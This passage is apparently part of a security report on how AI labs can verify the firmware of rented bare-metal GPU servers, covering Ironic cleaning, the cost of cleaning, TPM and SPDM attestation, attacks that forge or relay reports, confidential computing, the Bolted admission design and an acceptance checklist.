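OpenStack's default cleaning once did more on HPE servers. An earlier edition of *Node cleaning* lists an HPE driver that reset the BMC password, Secure Boot keys and UEFI settings unless the operator turned those steps off, though it still did not reflash the firmware. The current edition no longer lists that driver, and the general Redfish driver has no step for resetting the BMC password. A provider that has moved its HPE servers to Redfish should check whether it has lost this protection.

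OpenStack's security manual says Ironic includes no code to check or modify firmware, but the cleaning manual lists several steps that update firmware. The security manual seems to be out of date on this point, although it is right about Ironic's defaults.

Since the 2025.2 release, providers have been able to define automated cleaning in a runbook, a fixed list of steps. The runbook is a good place to require reflashing, but Ironic does not check that it includes any particular step, even disk erasure. An optional setting also lets the project that owns a server replace its runbook with one that does nothing. OpenStack advises using that setting only in trusted environments.

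Even if the provider turned on every firmware step, it would still depend on the returned server to carry them out. Ironic runs some steps in a small operating system on the host and sends the others to the BMC, and it does not supply a separate root of trust. If the BMC contained malware like iLOBleed, Ironic could receive a false success message and make the server available again.

The cleaning manual allows a provider to clean servers on the same network its tenants use, but the security manual says to keep outsiders off the cleaning network. The security manual's advice is better, especially because the network-boot flaw disclosed in October 2026 lets an attacker on that network target a server as it starts.

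OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025*, a July 2026 security notice, describes a flaw in Ironic that let a user with permission to deploy a server directly through Ironic send commands to that server's BMC. Closing the host channel would not have prevented this. OpenStack has released fixed versions, which a provider should install before relying on Ironic for cleaning.

### What cleaning costs

The main routine cost is the rental income lost while servers are being cleaned. For *n* servers with *g* GPUs each, a price of *p* per GPU-hour and a cleaning time of *t* hours, the loss is *n* × *g* × *p* × *t*. If cleaning takes 90 minutes and the price is $4 per GPU-hour, the provider loses $6 per GPU. Both figures are assumptions for illustration, and actual prices vary by GPU and contract.

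For one server with eight GPUs, this is 8 × $4 × 1.5, or $48. For 128 servers it is $6,144. Failed updates and damaged boards cost extra:

| Cost | Assumptions | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning one server | 8 GPUs unavailable for 1.5 hours | $48 |
| Cleaning 128 servers | 1,024 GPUs unavailable for 1.5 hours | $6,144 |
| Failed updates | 3 of the 128 servers, each offline for another 24 hours and needing $200 of labour | $2,904 |
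| One damaged board | A $10,000 replacement and two weeks offline | $20,752 |

On these assumptions, one damaged board costs more than three times as much as cleaning all 128 servers. A provider might therefore avoid reflashing because it fears breaking a board, even if it can spare the time for cleaning. A tested recovery method, such as a separate root of trust that can rewrite a failed BMC's firmware, would reduce that risk and improve security.

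The $6,144 in lost income is based on the provider cleaning all 128 servers at once. Ironic cleans at most 50 at a time by default, so the provider would need three rounds. If servers sat idle while waiting for the later rounds, the lost income would rise to $11,232. Operators can raise the limit, but the provider's network and staff must be able to handle the extra work.

Erasing the drives can add far more time. According to OpenStack, a full erase may take hours or days if the drives lack fast hardware-assisted erasure. A 24-hour erase would cost $768 per server at the assumed price, sixteen times as much as the 90-minute process. Ironic's quick alternative takes seconds to minutes because it removes only metadata, but someone with specialist tools may be able to recover the former tenant's files.

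The shorter the rental, the larger the share of its income that cleaning takes. At the assumed price, a 30-day rental brings in $23,040 per server, so a $48 cleaning costs about 0.2% of the income. For a one-day rental the share is about 6%, and a one-hour rental brings in $32, less than the cleaning costs. A provider that rents by the hour therefore has a much stronger reason to skip reflashing, and its servers also pass through more customers.

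The provider loses this income only if another customer is ready to rent the server. When demand is low, an extra 90 minutes costs the provider little. Providers are most tempted to shorten reclamation when GPUs are scarce, which is also when a lab is most likely to accept whatever server it can get.

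## Reading a server's firmware through attestation

After reflashing a server, the provider still has to confirm which firmware is on the server's chips. Version numbers are weak evidence because an implant can fake them, as iLOBleed did. Attestation instead produces a report of firmware hashes, signed with a key that the component's ordinary firmware should not be able to read. A lab that can obtain such a report can do its own check of the firmware, although no single report covers a whole GPU server.

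### Measured boot with a TPM

Measured boot keeps a record of what runs during startup but, unlike Secure Boot, doesn't block anything. Each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that also stores keys. Lacko and Švenda explain in *TPMSpy* (2026) that malicious firmware can still take control of the server, but should not be able to erase the record afterwards.

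The TPM keeps this record in 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with a new hash:

PCR_new = SHA-256(PCR_old || digest)

The digest is the hash of whatever the server has just measured, and || means joining two values end to end. Suppose a register starts as 32 zero bytes and records two events. (Real servers usually put these two in different registers.)

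1. The server measures its UEFI code, which has the hash *A*. The register becomes *P*₁ = SHA-256(32 zero bytes || *A*).
2. It measures the program that loads the operating system, which has the hash *B*. The register becomes *P*₂ = SHA-256(*P*₁ || *B*).

If a former tenant altered the UEFI code, its hash would no longer be *A*. Both *P*₁ and *P*₂ would change, even though the second program is unchanged. To hide the alteration, the former tenant would need a digest that returns the register to *P*₂, and nobody knows a practical way to find one with SHA-256.

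The chain is weakest at its start, because the first piece of code has to measure itself. If a former tenant could rewrite that code, the altered code could send the TPM the expected hash *A* for modified firmware, and all later measurements would match. A TPM's record of the UEFI firmware is therefore only as reliable as the protection on the first code to run. Separate hardware that checks the flash before the host starts, such as AWS's Nitro Controller, avoids this problem.

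### Checking a signed quote

A register holds only the final hash, so the server also keeps an event log that lists each measurement in order. A remote verifier uses the two together:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the chosen PCR values with its attestation key. The result is called a quote.
3. The verifier checks that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. As *Peacock* explains, the TPM's permanent identity key cannot sign quotes, so the verifier needs proof that both keys belong to the same chip.
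4. It checks the signature and the nonce. An old quote would contain the wrong nonce.
5. It repeats the PCR calculation for every entry in the log and confirms that the results match the quote.
6. It compares the hashes in the log with reference values for approved firmware and software.

In the example above, the log would contain *A* and *B*. The verifier would calculate *P*₂ from them, find the same value in the quote, and then look up *A* and *B* in its list of approved versions.

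Step 5 can detect a false log entry but not a component that the server never measured, because such a component leaves no entry and the calculation still works. Lacko and Švenda say there was no reliable way to check at scale that a log is complete, so they built a tool that records everything a virtual machine sends to a software TPM. They ran it on Linux systems released between 2020 and 2025 and found that some startup services were measured inconsistently, which made reliable attestation impossible on those systems. Their tests covered operating systems, not server firmware, but a lab could easily encounter the same inconsistency and mistake it for tampering.

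A quote is also useful only if the PCRs keep their values until the whole server restarts. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) got around this protection on a laptop and a workstation whose TPMs were separate chips. With less than ten minutes of physical access, they reset only the TPM and recreated the measurements of a normal start. A former tenant cannot normally touch the server, but the paper also cites research from 2024 that reset separate TPM chips using software alone. Neither result comes from a rented server. A lab can still ask whether its server's TPM is a separate chip or part of the processor. Werling and colleagues consider a TPM inside the processor safer.

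### Getting measurements from other components with SPDM

The TPM records only what the host's startup code sends to it. The BMC, the DPU and the GPUs start from their own firmware, which the host may never measure. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), another DMTF standard, lets these components provide signed measurements directly.

The requester first gets the component's certificates, which link its public key to the manufacturer. It then sends a nonce and a request for measurements. A root of trust in or beside the component signs the measurements together with the nonce, and the requester checks the signature and compares the measured hashes with reference values. Redfish has a standard place for these reports. *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023), a design document for OpenBMC, states that the reports can authenticate a device's identity, hardware configuration and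 firmware.

NVIDIA documents a complete attestation arrangement for the switch tray in its GB200 rack systems. Separate root-of-trust chips measure the BMC image, the UEFI code, a programmable logic chip and the firmware of the NVSwitch chips. Each component has two copies of its firmware in flash, and the root of trust measures both, so an implant in the backup copy should also change the report. The TPM measures some of the UEFI settings and the programs that load the operating system.

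The tray's BMC collects the SPDM reports and passes them to the verifier. A compromised BMC could withhold a report, but it could not forge one without the root of trust's private key. Attestation is therefore much better than relying on the BMC for a copy of its own firmware.

### Following a DPU report through Redfish

NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* gives the procedure for BlueField cards:

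1. The provider logs in to the DPU's BMC and asks which parts support attestation. There are two. One root of trust covers the DPU's Arm processors and network hardware, and the other covers the DPU's BMC.
2. The provider downloads the certificates for one of them.
3. It sends a 32-byte nonce and requests the measurements, which the BMC collects in the background.
4. It downloads the signed result and verifies it.

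For the BlueField-3, the first report contains eleven records. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists what each one contains:

| Records | Contents | Reference value from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version number | Yes |
| 2 | Firmware of the card's security controller | Yes |
| 3 | Network firmware | Yes |
| 4 | Arm firmware | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | Counters that block older firmware | No |
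| 7 to 10 | Security configuration | No |
| 11 | Device type | Yes |

None of the eleven records covers the DPU's operating system, which a tenant can replace if the provider leaves the card in its default mode. A provider could therefore get a clean report for all of the card's firmware while a former tenant's software was still running on it. The report is a good check after reflashing, but the provider also has to reinstall the operating system.

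The six records without reference values differ from card to card, so NVIDIA cannot publish hashes that are correct for every card. A provider can save these records when it first installs a card and check them for changes after each rental. An unexpected change in the security configuration would be a good reason to hold the server back.

### Following a GPU report through NVIDIA's verifier

The GPU report instead comes through the NVIDIA driver on the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced the process on an H100. The verifier first retrieves a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and the rest from the driver, but the verifier replaces the last one, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

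The GPU then returns a signed report with 64 measurement records. The verifier reads the GPU's firmware and driver versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions, and compares them with the records. The reference files give the records generic numbered names, so a lab can confirm that a record matches but cannot tell from its name which part of the GPU it describes.

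According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the GPU signs measurements of the firmware in its flash (the VBIOS), its fuses (permanent hardware settings), and the firmware that the driver loads onto it at startup. The GPU does not measure the driver itself. The person who started the thread had loaded a modified driver and found that verification still passed. A lab therefore has to check the driver separately, for example by installing it from a disk image whose hash it has verified.

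According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the current version of the verifier separately reports whether the nonce matched, whether each certificate is valid, whether the measurements matched, and whether the GPU's debugging features are on. It gives a warning if NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, so a lab should decide in advance whether to accept a GPU with that warning. The page lists Ampere and Hopper GPUs as passing the architecture check but does not mention the newer Blackwell, so a lab renting B200 or B300 servers should test the verifier on one before making verification a condition of delivery.

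Some attestation failures are harmless. On Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA can repair faulty memory by permanently switching off part of it, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than 550.127.05 do not recognise the repair, so attestation can fail on a good GPU. A mismatch is a reason to hold the server and investigate, but it does not prove that the lab has found an implant.

GPUs also have a defence that works even if nobody reads the attestation report. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that these GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. This fills part of the gap in the earlier inventory. To leave working code in a GPU, a former tenant would need a flaw in the signature check or in firmware that NVIDIA had signed.

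### What the reports cover

The table combines these reports with two others. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards also support SPDM. HPE shows how its BMC can fetch signed measurements from a storage controller.

| Component | Documented coverage | Not covered or not established | Who can normally request it |
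|---|---|---|---|
| Host UEFI firmware | Code, and some settings, through the TPM; code through a separate root of trust on some boards | Settings that the server does not measure | Tenant for the TPM, if the provider has enabled it; provider for the rest |
| BMC | Firmware image, on boards with a root of trust for the BMC | Accounts, settings and code running in memory | Provider |
| DPU (BlueField-3) | Security controller, network and Arm firmware; the DPU's BMC | The DPU's operating system | Provider |
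| GPU | VBIOS, fuses and firmware loaded by the driver | The driver itself | Tenant, in confidential mode |
| Network cards | Firmware on recent ConnectX models; also the server maker's configuration on the ConnectX-8 | Older cards and other brands | Depends on the server |
| Drives | Some HPE storage controllers | Firmware in the drives themselves | Provider |
| Board controllers | Programmable logic and NVSwitch chips on the GB200 switch tray | Power supplies and most small controllers | Provider |

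The entries for board controllers come from a switch tray, and an eight-GPU server may have a different set of root-of-trust chips. NVIDIA's firmware list for the DGX B200 includes such chips, so similar reports may be available. A lab should ask the server's manufacturer which components support SPDM and what the reference values are for each one.

Attestation is weakest for drives. A storage controller's measurements do not show what firmware is in the drives attached to it, and many GPU servers connect their NVMe drives directly to the processors. For most labs, reflashing will be the only available way to gain assurance about drive firmware.

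### What the tenant can check without the provider

The provider can collect most of these reports because it has the BMC password. NVIDIA's examples for the DPU use the root login, which no sensible provider would give a tenant. A tenant can usually get reports only from components the host can reach, which are the TPM and sometimes the GPUs.

Oracle offers its bare-metal tenants measured boot at no extra charge. The tenant turns it on when creating the server, and can then view and download the measurements stored in the TPM. Oracle uses them to check that nothing has changed from one start to the next. This helps against an intruder who arrives during the rental, but much less against a former tenant, because an implant already in the UEFI firmware at the first start would become part of the baseline for later checks. To detect it, the new tenant would need a reference value from Oracle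 or the manufacturer for the firmware that Oracle installs.

The provider could close much of the gap by relaying attestation requests and reports between the lab and the BMC's root of trust. The lab would send a nonce, the provider would use it to request a signed report, and the lab would verify the signature itself. The provider could not alter the measurements, and the lab would not need a BMC password. SPDM already supports this exchange, so the service depends on whether the provider is willing to build it.

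The Bolted system had a tenant-run attestation service working on bare metal in 2019, but Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues noted that no standard method then existed for attesting GPU or network-card firmware. SPDM has since provided one. A provider that says it cannot offer any evidence about these components either uses old hardware or has not turned SPDM on.

### How a bad server can produce a clean report

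A former tenant can most easily pass attestation by changing something it doesn't measure, such as the BMC's accounts or the unsigned configuration files that Moore's team found. A matching firmware hash doesn't show whether either has been changed.

An attacker can also change code in memory after the server has measured it, and a measurement of the flash could still match its reference value. A restart clears the change, but an attacker who can still reach the server's boot network could use the network-boot flaw of October 2026 to repeat it at every start.

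**Approved versions with known flaws.** Matching a reference value confirms that the firmware is an official release, but many official releases have security flaws. A server with the network-boot flaw would still match the manufacturer's reference value for that version. A lab therefore needs its own list of acceptable versions, shorter than the manufacturer's list of genuine ones, and has to update it as researchers find new flaws. Limits on downgrades also help. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that servers using NVIDIA's confidential features on Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later are not supported in downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier. It does not say whether the hardware blocks the downgrade.

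For the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. This is practical, since serial numbers and similar data differ on every machine, but it means a successful result may cover only part of the report. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* likewise includes only the PCRs that stay the same across machines and configurations. The settings a former tenant is most likely to change are also the ones most likely to vary between servers. A lab that receives a pass should ask how many measurements the verifier compared and how many it skipped.

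Attestation assumes that only the genuine component has its private key. An attacker who extracts that key can sign a report with any measurements they like. The manufacturer can revoke the matching certificate only after someone discovers the theft. NVIDIA's GPU verifier checks for revoked certificates. An attacker who steals a firmware-signing key can make firmware that passes the update check, but its hash would still differ from the reference value unless the attacker could also change the published references.

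**Relayed reports.** *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a relay attack, in which a compromised machine forwards the verifier's request to a clean machine and returns the clean machine's report as its own. The signature is valid, the measurements are correct, and the nonce is fresh because the clean machine has just signed it, so every check passes even though the report describes the wrong server.

A former tenant could attempt to relay attestation requests by leaving an implant on one rented server and renting another of the same model to answer them. The implant would have to intercept the requests on the host and reach the second machine over the network, which is much harder than adding a BMC account. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats relaying as the main threat to reports about where a machine is running, and finds that bare metal is more exposed than servers whose host software the provider manages.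 It notes that a simple relay often fails when the verifier compares two kinds of report, because the distant TPM's measurements won't match those of the local machine.

The best defence is for the provider to give the lab a list of each server's TPM, CPU and GPU identities, recorded before the first rental. The lab can then reject even a valid report if it comes from other hardware. Isolating the new server's network during the check also helps, because an implant then cannot relay the request to another machine.

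Even a genuine report describes the firmware only as it was when the root of trust measured it. After reflashing, a server that had an implant last week will give the same report as one that never did. This is mostly fine for a new tenant, since only the current firmware can harm them. But a lab that used a server last month cannot find out whether its credentials were safe then by running attestation today. It would need reports saved from that time.

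### Can confidential computing make the old firmware matter less?

Confidential computing addresses the same risk differently, by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that software and firmware outside that machine cannot read. Intel's version is TDX, which DigitalOcean's tenants can ask staff to enable, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a matching mode that extends this protection to GPU memory and data moving between the CPU and GPU.

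If this works as designed, the lab depends much less on the server's past. Gu and colleagues say the design assumes an attacker who may already control the boot firmware, the host's operating system and the BMC, and may have tried to install altered firmware in the GPU. An implant in the BMC that read the host's memory would get only encrypted data. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPU also blocks the BMC from every path to tenant data and lets it read only basic information about the card's health. Resetting the GPU destroys the keys from the previous session.

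The lab can then refuse to release its model until the machine has passed attestation. NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for planning such systems, bases the release of keys on measurements of the CPU and GPU, while the operator confirms the UEFI and BMC versions from hardware records. This division is reasonable if the encryption holds, but it means a successful key release is not evidence that the BMC is clean.

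A compromised BMC could still turn the server off or damage it, since confidential computing does not protect availability. Network and disk traffic also needs its own encryption once it leaves the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues point to several flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP that required firmware updates, which are the provider's responsibility on a rented server. They also reported to NVIDIA that some messages between the CPU and the GPU's controller had unencrypted labels, which an attacker might use to reorder or repeat commands.

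**Support on bare metal.** NVIDIA's GPU mode needs a confidential virtual machine on a processor with TDX or AMD's equivalent, so a lab that runs its operating system directly on the server does not get this protection. The lab could still rent a bare-metal server and run one large confidential virtual machine on it, with all eight GPUs attached, if the provider enables the necessary UEFI settings. The lab would lose some of the simplicity of bare metal.

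Eight-GPU Hopper servers do not encrypt data travelling directly between the GPUs, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Blackwell GPUs do encrypt this data.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on a single server with eight B200s, with confidential computing on and off and nothing else changed. With it on, running a finished model was about 1% to 3% slower when the software was configured well, and 30% to 40% slower when it was configured poorly. Training was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs exchange so much data, all of which has to be encrypted.

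At the prices assumed earlier, a training slowdown of 10% to 13% wastes roughly $2,300 to $3,000 of one server's 30-day rental, while reflashing the server costs about $48. Reflashing is therefore much better value for a lab that only wants protection against former tenants. Confidential computing is easier to justify for a lab that also worries about the provider's staff, or one that mostly runs finished models. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so a lab cannot use their figures to estimate the cost on a large training cluster. They also tested only speed and assumed that the security works.

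*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack, disclosed in 2025, on the attestation that all of this relies on. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a memory module and the server board and observes the encrypted data. Because TDX always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, they could work out an Intel attestation key from the patterns. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's own checks rated it as trustworthy.

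With that key, they could sign false TDX reports for a machine with no protection. The stolen CPU key also let them carry out a relay attack of the kind described above, in which they presented an NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer as their own and passed GPU attestation while running the work unprotected. Kostal's (2026) draft standard, *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, would tie a virtual machine and its GPUs together in one attestation result on Microsoft's Azure cloud. That should make GPU reports from other machines easier to catch, but it would probably not help if the attacker could also forge the CPU's part of the result.

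AMD's processors have similar weaknesses. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from software running inside a confidential virtual machine on a current AMD server. Wilke, in a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, used a different method to show that someone with brief access to the memory modules could forge SEV-SNP attestation reports. Intel's TDX checks for Wilke's attack at startup.

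TEE.fail requires physical access, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. A dishonest provider could easily meet both requirements, and Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope for their products. Confidential computing is therefore weaker protection against the provider than its marketing suggests.

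A former tenant cannot attach a device to a server in someone else's data centre, but they could buy their own server, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign false reports for an infected machine they had rented and returned. Nobody has demonstrated this attack, and it would take considerable skill, but it is possible in principle because a key taken from one machine can sign reports for another. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the underlying encryption in current processors with an update.

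The remedy Chuang and colleagues describe is to accept reports only from particular CPUs known to be in a secure building. A lab can do this if its provider supplies the identity of each server's processors. The lab would then reject reports signed with a key stolen from any other machine.

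## Checking a delivered server before it joins the lab's cluster

Attestation protects a lab only if the lab reads the report before it gives the server anything worth stealing. If the lab installs its cluster keys first and checks the firmware a week later, an implant has a week to copy the keys. The lab therefore needs a holding stage in which it examines the server before supplying any secrets or connecting it to other machines.

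Bolted, a research system from 2019, is the most complete published design for a holding stage that the tenant controls. Its developers came from Boston University, Northeastern University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the investment firm Two Sigma.

### How Bolted admits a server

The provider has to run only one part of Bolted, a small isolation service that allocates servers and configures the network switches. According to Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, the tenant can run everything else, including the service that installs the operating system and the one that checks attestation reports. A server joins the tenant's network in five steps:

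1. The tenant reserves a server, and the isolation service moves it into an "airlock". This holding network is separate from the tenant's other servers and from other servers awaiting checks, so an infected server cannot infect a clean one.
2. The server starts LinuxBoot, an open-source replacement for much of the UEFI firmware. If LinuxBoot is not in the server's flash, the manufacturer's firmware starts first and the server downloads and measures LinuxBoot's main part. LinuxBoot clears the memory and downloads a small attestation program.
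3. That program, part of the open-source system Keylime, sends a signed TPM quote to a verifier, which the tenant can run outside the cloud. The verifier compares the measurements with the tenant's approved list. The tenant also checks that the TPM is the one the provider has listed for that server.
4. If everything matches, Keylime sends the server an encrypted package containing the tenant's operating-system kernel and the keys for its disk and network.
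5. The isolation service moves the server into the tenant's network, where the kernel starts and uses the keys. A server that fails goes into a separate pool, cut off from the rest of the cloud.

Anyone who compiles LinuxBoot from the same source code gets an identical image, so the tenant can calculate the expected hash without asking the provider. For the manufacturer's own firmware, the tenant has to rely on measurements the provider publishes.

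Keylime can keep checking the server after admission. In one test, the researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime detected it in under a second, and within about three seconds the other servers had cut off their encrypted connections to that machine.

A lab could let the provider run the attestation service if it worries only about former tenants, but would run its own if it also worries about the provider's staff.

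### Bolted's speed and trust assumptions

*A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (Mosayyebzadeh, Ravago and colleagues, 2019) reports that attestation added little time in an early prototype on a Dell R630 server. With the manufacturer's firmware, the server was ready in just under four minutes without attestation and just over five with it, an increase of about 25%. The more secure arrangement, attestation with LinuxBoot in flash, was faster than either, at just over three minutes, because LinuxBoot itself starts faster.

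The main Bolted paper also reports that provisioning a server with the manufacturer's firmware took about seven minutes for a tenant who distrusted the provider and encrypted all disk and network traffic. Foreman, a common provisioning tool with no security checks, took 1.6 times as long, mainly because it copied the whole operating system to a local disk and restarted the server. Bolted's servers ran from a network disk and fetched only the parts of the operating system they needed.

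The researchers also started sixteen Dell blade servers together, which took around eight minutes with attestation. The blades had no TPM chips, so the team emulated the chips in software. The test is good evidence about speed but not about protection. Neither paper includes a test of a GPU server, which has more components to start and check.

Bolted's prototype had only one airlock, so servers had to pass through it one at a time. At one minute each, 128 servers would take more than two hours. Keeping all 1,024 GPUs idle during that time would cost about $8,700 at the $4 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. If the servers went through separate airlocks at the same time, the extra minute would cost about $68. A lab that copies the design should therefore ask for many small holding networks.

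A tenant using Bolted still has to trust the provider to keep servers physically secure, make them available, and correctly record which TPM belongs to which server. The researchers assumed that the provider's internal rules would stop a single rogue employee from changing both the firmware and the published measurements. A tenant who doesn't encrypt network traffic also has to trust the isolation service, which the researchers kept to about 3,000 lines of code so that outsiders could inspect it.

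Encryption would slow some labs' work considerably. In tests on sixteen servers, it slowed one scientific program by about 18% and made another, which exchanged data constantly, take about three times as long. Distributed training also exchanges data constantly, so its slowdown would probably be closer to that of the second program, although it may be smaller on current hardware.

A bigger weakness, which Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, is that Bolted checks only firmware that runs on the main processors and would miss altered firmware in the BMC, GPUs, network cards or drives. Bolted would therefore have admitted the server that Eclypsium altered in the Cloudborne experiment. A lab using the design today should add SPDM reports where the hardware supports them.

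### What has come of the design

In 2019 the team said Bolted was going into production, mainly for organisations that shared a data centre and wanted to lend each other servers. That work continued as Elastic Secure Infrastructure (ESI), whose project page lists both Bolted papers as background. Red Hat Research's *OpenShift on elastic secure bare metal infrastructure* (2022) describes ESI as a way to make better use of bare-metal machines and lease idle ones to trusted partners.

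According to Red Hat Research Quarterly, ESI's engineers deployed a pilot at a Massachusetts data centre in 2021 but were still working to add software attestation. ESI now has a guide to running Keylime alongside its main provisioning system. The leasing and network isolation are therefore further along than the tenant-run checks, which the tenant or operator still has to set up separately.

That guide tells operators to turn off the check of the TPM's manufacturer certificate if the chip lacks one. A lab should not do this, because without the certificate it cannot tell a real TPM from a software imitation, and an implant could run an imitation that reports whatever measurements the lab expects.

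No commercial GPU cloud appears to offer the whole Bolted design, but some offer parts of it. Lambda's new bare-metal service gives tenants direct access to the TPM, which lets them run a Bolted-style check of the host, while Lambda keeps control of the BMC and DPU. Lambda advertises this as "full-stack attestation", which overstates the coverage because a TPM does not measure the firmware in the BMC, the DPU or the GPUs.

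NVIDIA's Infra Controller has a similar admission process, but the provider runs it. A server that fails does not receive the certificates it needs to communicate with the controller, and it retries every minute for up to ten years. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* calls the method "trust on first use" because the controller treats a server as clean when it first arrives and uses its measurements from then as reference values. This is reasonable for a server straight from the factory, but not for one that other tenants have already used.

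The provider can also set the controller to approve every report automatically. NVIDIA calls this "accept anything" attestation and advises caution. A provider could truthfully tell a lab that it has enabled attestation even though no server can fail the check.

### An acceptance procedure for a lab

US government guidance on newly bought computers suits rented servers fairly well. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends testing every machine automatically on delivery, preferably on an isolated network. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype of such a process, built using equipment from Dell, HPE, Intel and other manufacturers.

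Both rely on the Platform Certificate, a document signed by the manufacturer that ties a machine's serial number to its TPM and lists its internal components. Some manufacturers supply it only as an option, so a provider may not have ordered one. Without a certificate, the next best option is a component list that the provider made when the server was new.

The lab should run its verifier on a machine outside the rental and start each server from an image it has built itself. It can then work in this order:

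1. Record the serial numbers of the server, GPUs, drives and network cards, and the TPM's public identity key. Compare them with the Platform Certificate or the provider's list. A batch of 128 servers should have 128 different TPM identities.
2. Put the server on a holding network from which it can reach only the verifier.
3. Send a fresh nonce and request attestation from the TPM and GPUs. Ask the provider to relay requests to the BMC and DPUs.
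4. List the firmware version of every component, including those that cannot provide an attestation report.
5. Compare the versions with the lab's approved list, and compare the boot order, Secure Boot and IOMMU settings with the agreed configuration.
6. Inspect the BMC's accounts and logs, or the provider's export of them.
7. Release the secrets that this server needs, and connect it to the cluster.

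An implant could evade any one of these checks:

| Check | Access needed | What a pass supports | How an implant could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Administrator on the host; a trusted list | The lab has the listed server and parts | Report false serial numbers, though copying a TPM's private key is much harder |
| Isolation | Control of the tenant's network | The host cannot reach the cluster or send data out | Wait until isolation ends, or use the BMC's own network port |
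| TPM attestation | Administrator on the host, with the TPM enabled | UEFI code and measured settings match approved values | Change something the server does not measure, or the code that makes the first measurement |
| GPU attestation | Administrator on the host, with the GPU in confidential mode | The GPU has approved firmware | Exploit a flaw in approved firmware |
| BMC and DPU attestation | The provider's help | The measured firmware images match | Stay in accounts, settings, working memory or the DPU's operating system |
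| Firmware inventory | Administrator on the host; the provider for the BMC and some small controllers | Components report approved versions | Report a false version, as iLOBleed did |
| Settings | Administrator on the host | Startup settings match the agreed configuration | Return false values to the operating system |
| BMC accounts and logs | Read-only BMC access or an export | No obvious leftover account or unexplained login | Hide the account and delete log entries |
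| Release of secrets | A key service that the lab runs | Only servers that passed receive keys | Stay inactive until the keys arrive |

The checks work better together because one may catch an implant that another misses. For example, if an implant reports a false firmware version, the firmware hash in a signed report would still not match the expected value, as long as a separate root of trust measures the firmware.

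The lab should read the settings recorded in the TPM's event log as well as comparing the hashes. On a Dell server in NVIDIA's documentation, one register records the boot order, and another records Secure Boot and the protection against devices reading memory during startup. The server's log shows both protections turned off. The log is from the provider's own maintenance image, so this isn't a sign of an attack. But if a provider recorded its reference values in that state, later servers could match them and still have Secure Boot off.

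A lab with many identical servers can also compare them with each other. If 127 servers have the same value in a register and one does not, that server is worth investigating even if nobody has published a reference value. This method cannot detect a change that is present on every server.

**Firmware versions.** Nanos and colleagues provide a free tool that compares the firmware versions a tenant can see with a list of minimum safe versions, which they update daily. One low-rated provider failed all four checks they show, including the one for network-card firmware. The tool cannot check firmware that a tenant cannot access, so the lab still needs the provider's report for the BMC.

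The lab should also confirm that the host has no direct connection to the DPU's management side. A connection suggests that the previous tenant may have had the same access, though it doesn't prove that anyone has altered the DPU. If the lab finds one, it should ask the provider to reinstall the DPU's firmware and operating system before going further.

Diamond and colleagues obtained signed firmware hashes from three Seagate hard drives. Seagate gave the expected values directly to the project team, so a lab with similar drives would have to ask Seagate for them. The NVMe drives in a GPU server may not provide signed firmware hashes.

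**BMC accounts.** A lab should not be able to list the BMC's accounts from the host, because a careful provider will have closed that channel. If it can, the previous tenant could probably have added an account, and the lab should treat the open channel as a failed check even if no account looks suspicious. A better source is a read-only export from the provider that shows each account, its privilege level and when its password was last changed. According to NVIDIA, version 2.1 of the Infra Controller can change BMC and UEFI passwords while a server has no tenant, so providers that use it have little excuse for keeping the old ones.

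The exported account list will look normal even if the former tenant knows the password to one of the provider's own accounts. The date of the last password change is therefore as important as the names on the list.

### Why a sample is not enough

A lab that receives 128 servers might test 32 of them and accept the rest if those 32 pass. If one of the 128 is compromised, a random sample of 32 has a 75% chance of leaving it out. NSA accepts testing a random subset only until the organisation has automated the process, and then wants every device tested.

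Suppose *K* of *N* servers have an implant and the lab tests *n* at random. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Of these, C(*N* − *K*, *n*) contain only clean servers. The probability that the sample includes at least one altered server is therefore:

P = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

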